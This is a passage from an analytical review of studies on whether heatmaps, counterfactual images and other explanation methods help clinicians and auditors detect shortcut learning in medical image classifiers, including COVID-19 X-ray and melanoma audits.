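The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, mainly because they diagnosed conditions that the patients didn't have. Heatmaps reduced this loss by an estimated 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore rules out a full recovery, but heatmaps might have prevented more than half of the loss. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the heatmaps obviously wrong and had expected the clinicians to notice.

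This experiment measured diagnostic accuracy, which can show whether clinicians resisted bad advice but not whether they found the shortcut. A clinician could reject a wrong prediction because the laboratory results contradicted it, without looking at the heatmap. Another could notice that the heatmap marked the spine and still assume that the model had detected something there. Even a clinician who realised that the model was relying on bones would have to work out that the shortcut was the patient's age.

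The clinicians also had little chance of working out the rule, because they saw only three cases from a biased model, in the same session as three from a sensible one. People who saw the Two4Two grid had 50 pictures to compare. The clinicians were experts in treating patients, but not necessarily in reading X-rays or heatmaps. The researchers list this as a limitation, along with the artificial setting of an online survey.

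### More expertise, and better advice

Experienced radiologists resist wrong advice better than inexperienced ones, but it still makes them much less accurate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment didn't include heatmaps, so it shows only how well expertise protects people who don't have them.

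In other studies, experts did benefit from heatmaps. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI's output came with heatmaps. The same article concedes that such explanations may not reliably reveal a spurious correlation. This is consistent with Jabbour's results, because a heatmap can help a radiologist find a lesion without showing that the model relies on age.

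The benefit is also inconsistent. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when SmoothGrad heatmaps were added, but the second increase was not significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The study rated most rigorous in the review compared three kinds of explanation with 118 participants who were not medical experts, and counterfactual images scored best for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

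Clinicians don't always act on their doubts about an AI. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway. So a doctor might correctly name a model's shortcut and still follow its next prediction. More importantly here, doctors who make poor diagnoses with an AI may still have noticed something odd about it.

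### An audit of COVID-19 classifiers

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from audits, in which researchers investigate a realistic classifier without having planted a shortcut in it. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined networks that they had trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using the same approach as several recent publications. All the positive X-rays came from a collection of images from scientific articles and websites, and all the negative ones from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the disease perfectly.

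The networks did very well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. The positive patients in Spain might have had fewer visible signs of the disease, so the researchers also counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs, and the loss persisted.

To find out which cues were responsible, they used a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many real X-rays as baselines instead of using one black image. The heatmaps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also frequently marked the letters that label the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a generator to make negative X-rays look like positive ones and vice versa. It changed the lungs in ways that fit the disease, but it also added or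 removed the letters and altered the borders.

The generator learned what distinguishes the two collections of X-rays, which isn't necessarily what the classifiers use. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that the classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, and concluded that the generator had changed most of the features the classifiers relied on. That conclusion is too strong, because the result shows only that the changes together were enough to change the output, and one of them might have caused nearly all of the effect.

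Their next test was much more convincing because it changed one suspected cue at a time. They swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. For the negative X-ray, the network's log odds of COVID-19 (the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease) rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of the random swaps had a larger effect. For the positive X-ray, the log odds fell by 5.63, and no random swap lowered them as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the upper corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, raised the log odds by 6.57.

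These figures show that the letters and the shoulders mattered a great deal in these X-rays. They don't show how many patients' predictions would change, because the 1,000 comparisons used different patches, not different patients. The spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used for their planted hospital tags would measure that.

We also can't tell how much the explanations contributed. The researchers interpreted the heatmaps themselves and had no second team working without heatmaps for comparison. They knew from the start that the positive and negative X-rays came from different places, which gave them a strong reason to look for letters and differences in positioning. Some of these differences were visible without any explanation method, in an average of all the images from each source. That average couldn't show that the network used the letters, but it could have given the researchers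 the idea for the swap.

### Dermatologists and counterfactual images

A later audit gave medical experts a more systematic role. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers that tell melanoma from harmless lookalikes in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, the preprint of *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps for the public. Many of the signs dermatologists use, such as several colours or an irregular network of pigment, overlap in the image or spread across it, so the researchers expected heatmaps to be of little use.

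For each photograph, a generator produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists compared the versions side by side. They said which looked more like a melanoma and described every difference they noticed, at first in their own words. After each had done 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions into a list of attributes, and the dermatologists could then choose from the list or add to it. They didn't know which version the classifier had labeled malignant or which of the five classifiers the pair came from.

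The audit used 192 photographs, and judging 20 pairs took about half an hour. If both dermatologists judged every pair for all five classifiers, each spent about 24 hours on 960 pairs.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it usually went with "malignant", as it would for a dermatologist. The dermatologists also found many differences in the skin around the lesion. For some classifiers, hair or visible skin grooves went with "benign". A pinker picture pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant". Darker surrounding skin consistently went with "malignant" in ordinary photographs, especially for a classifier whose training images showed only light skin. The classifier may associate dark skin itself with malignancy, or it may be responding to poor lighting, and the counterfactual images couldn't show which.

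Medical knowledge helped the dermatologists describe such differences precisely, but it didn't always settle whether a cue was a shortcut. Brown spots on the surrounding skin can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, but no established guideline uses them for diagnosis. Hair may indicate where on the body the lesion is. Agreement with dermatologists was not a reliable sign of a good classifier. The app Scanoma agreed with them most about which picture looked more malignant, but other classifiers made more accurate predictions.

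Irrelevant changes in counterfactual images can mislead people, as the faint background changes did in the Two4Two study. DeGrave and colleagues tried to prevent them by changing how they trained the generator. An earlier version of their method rewarded the generator for imitating real images that the classifier had put in the target class, including their irrelevant features. In the new version, the generator only had to produce a realistic image that stayed close to the original and got the right score from the classifier. This removes one reason for irrelevant changes but doesn't rule them out.

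The researchers therefore tested one of the findings by shifting the colours of 20,260 images and recording each classifier's output. Making the images pinker moved one classifier's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. This is good evidence that a pink tint affects the classifiers' outputs, and it makes the other findings somewhat more believable. But the researchers had no reliable way to add skin grooves or a pigment network without changing anything else, so most of the attributes remain unconfirmed.

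### A test with the answers but without the experts

Neither audit had a full list of the networks' shortcuts, so nobody knows which ones the experts missed. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) added known shortcuts to chest X-rays, trained networks to detect an enlarged heart, and measured by computer which explanations showed the shortcuts. In the training data, 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive X-rays contained a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting cover over the lower part of the image.

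Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|C|},$$

where $C$ is the set of pixels that the artefact covers and $T$ is the tenth of the picture that the explanation marks most strongly. If half of the tag lies within that tenth, the score is 0.5. A second measure checks whether the explanation changes when the artefact appears and the prediction flips.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP, which estimates the contribution of image regions much as LIME does, was extremely good at marking the tag but struggled with the vertical lines. Attri-Net, a network that draws a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on that map, was the only method that marked the lines in a way the researchers found understandable. Guided backpropagation gave similar scores whether or not the training data contained the shortcut.

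The last comparison has a flaw. Sun and colleagues evaluated only X-rays on which adding the artefact changed the prediction, and they wanted a score of zero for networks trained without it. But if the artefact changes the prediction, the network has responded to it on that image, even if no training image contained it, so a correct heatmap should mark it. A better control would use images on which adding the artefact does not change the prediction.

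The results still suggest that the gradient methods in the hospital-tag experiments may not be representative of all heatmaps. But nobody tested whether a radiologist would draw the right conclusion from a SHAP map. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment saw heatmaps that were supposed to be obviously wrong and followed the biased model anyway. Sun and colleagues list experiments with people as future work.

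### How practitioners look for bugs

People who build classifiers are another kind of expert. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, first interviewed practitioners about how they look for faults. They typically formed a hypothesis from one picture and then checked it on others. For example, they might suspect that a bird species classifier recognises the Gila woodpecker by the cactus it sits on. They might then look for pictures of woodpeckers without a cactus, and ask what the model would predict if the cactus were gone.

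The researchers then built a tool that supported this way of working and watched 18 practitioners use it. The tool combined performance figures, pictures, heatmaps and written summaries of the features the model used, and people could consult them in any order. Two-thirds of the practitioners identified bugs, using several kinds of explanation in no standard sequence. Some identified the wrong bugs because of confirmation bias: they read the explanations as support for what they already believed.

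Two-thirds is encouraging, but with 18 people the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. Everyone used the same tool, so the study can't show how many would have found the bugs from the pictures and predictions alone. The mistaken bug reports came from people who knew how classifiers work, so technical expertise evidently doesn't prevent false alarms.

### Controlled tests against audits

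The controlled tests probably underestimate what a determined expert could achieve. The dermatologists may have spent about 24 hours on their pairs, whereas Jabbour's clinicians saw three cases from a biased model. An auditor can also choose what to look at next. Someone who suspects that the model relies on the cactus can search for pictures of woodpeckers in trees, while most participants in the controlled tests saw only the pictures the researchers had selected.

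Programs can help auditors choose which images to examine first. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) sort images into groups by where in each image a classifier seems to use a shortcut. Some groups contain a large share of the classifier's errors, so an expert with little time could start with those. Like the earlier method it builds on, this one requires somebody to name the attribute behind the shortcut first.

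An auditor's largest advantage is being able to change a cue and see whether the model's prediction changes. This makes false alarms easy to rule out, so an explanation can be useful even if it makes people suspect too many cues. In the Two4Two study, an auditor who wrongly suspected the background could have ruled it out by changing the background and checking the prediction.

This works only for cues that somebody can change cleanly. Adding a disease to an X-ray is harder than swapping the letters on it. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a program that adds a chosen finding to an existing X-ray. In an evaluation with radiologists, the altered images looked realistic, contained the right finding and largely preserved everything else. The paper's tests with the program suggest that leading diagnostic models may take shortcuts.

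*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) proposes a way to check a written explanation of a classifier without any editing. A model that processes both images and text follows the explanation to score pieces of an image, and a program compares those scores with the classifier's logits. A poor match counts against the explanation, but a good match is weaker evidence because two cues that usually occur together would predict the logits about equally well.

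Researchers can confirm the shortcuts that an audit reports by changing the cue, but they can't count the ones it missed. The COVID-19 audit established that the letters and the position of the shoulders mattered. The same networks might also have other shortcuts, so we can't calculate a hit rate like the one for the Two4Two participants.

Published audits are also a biased sample, because finding a shortcut makes a better paper than finding nothing. Suppose 100 teams audit a classifier with heatmaps and 20 find a real shortcut. If 18 of those 20 publish but only 4 of the other 80 do, readers will see 22 audits with a success rate of 82%, although the true rate is 20%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Researchers also choose promising cases. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee picked networks whose training data made shortcuts likely. That was a sensible choice for a warning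 about COVID-19 research, but we can learn little from it about how often heatmaps would reveal a shortcut in an ordinary classifier.

An audit without a comparison group can't separate what the explanation contributed from what the expert already knew. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a clinician suspected that a classifier for collapsed lungs might rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. The suspicion came from medical knowledge, not from a heatmap. An AI coding agent then developed a classifier that depended much less on the drains. In every patient group the researchers tested, it also did better on patients without a drain.
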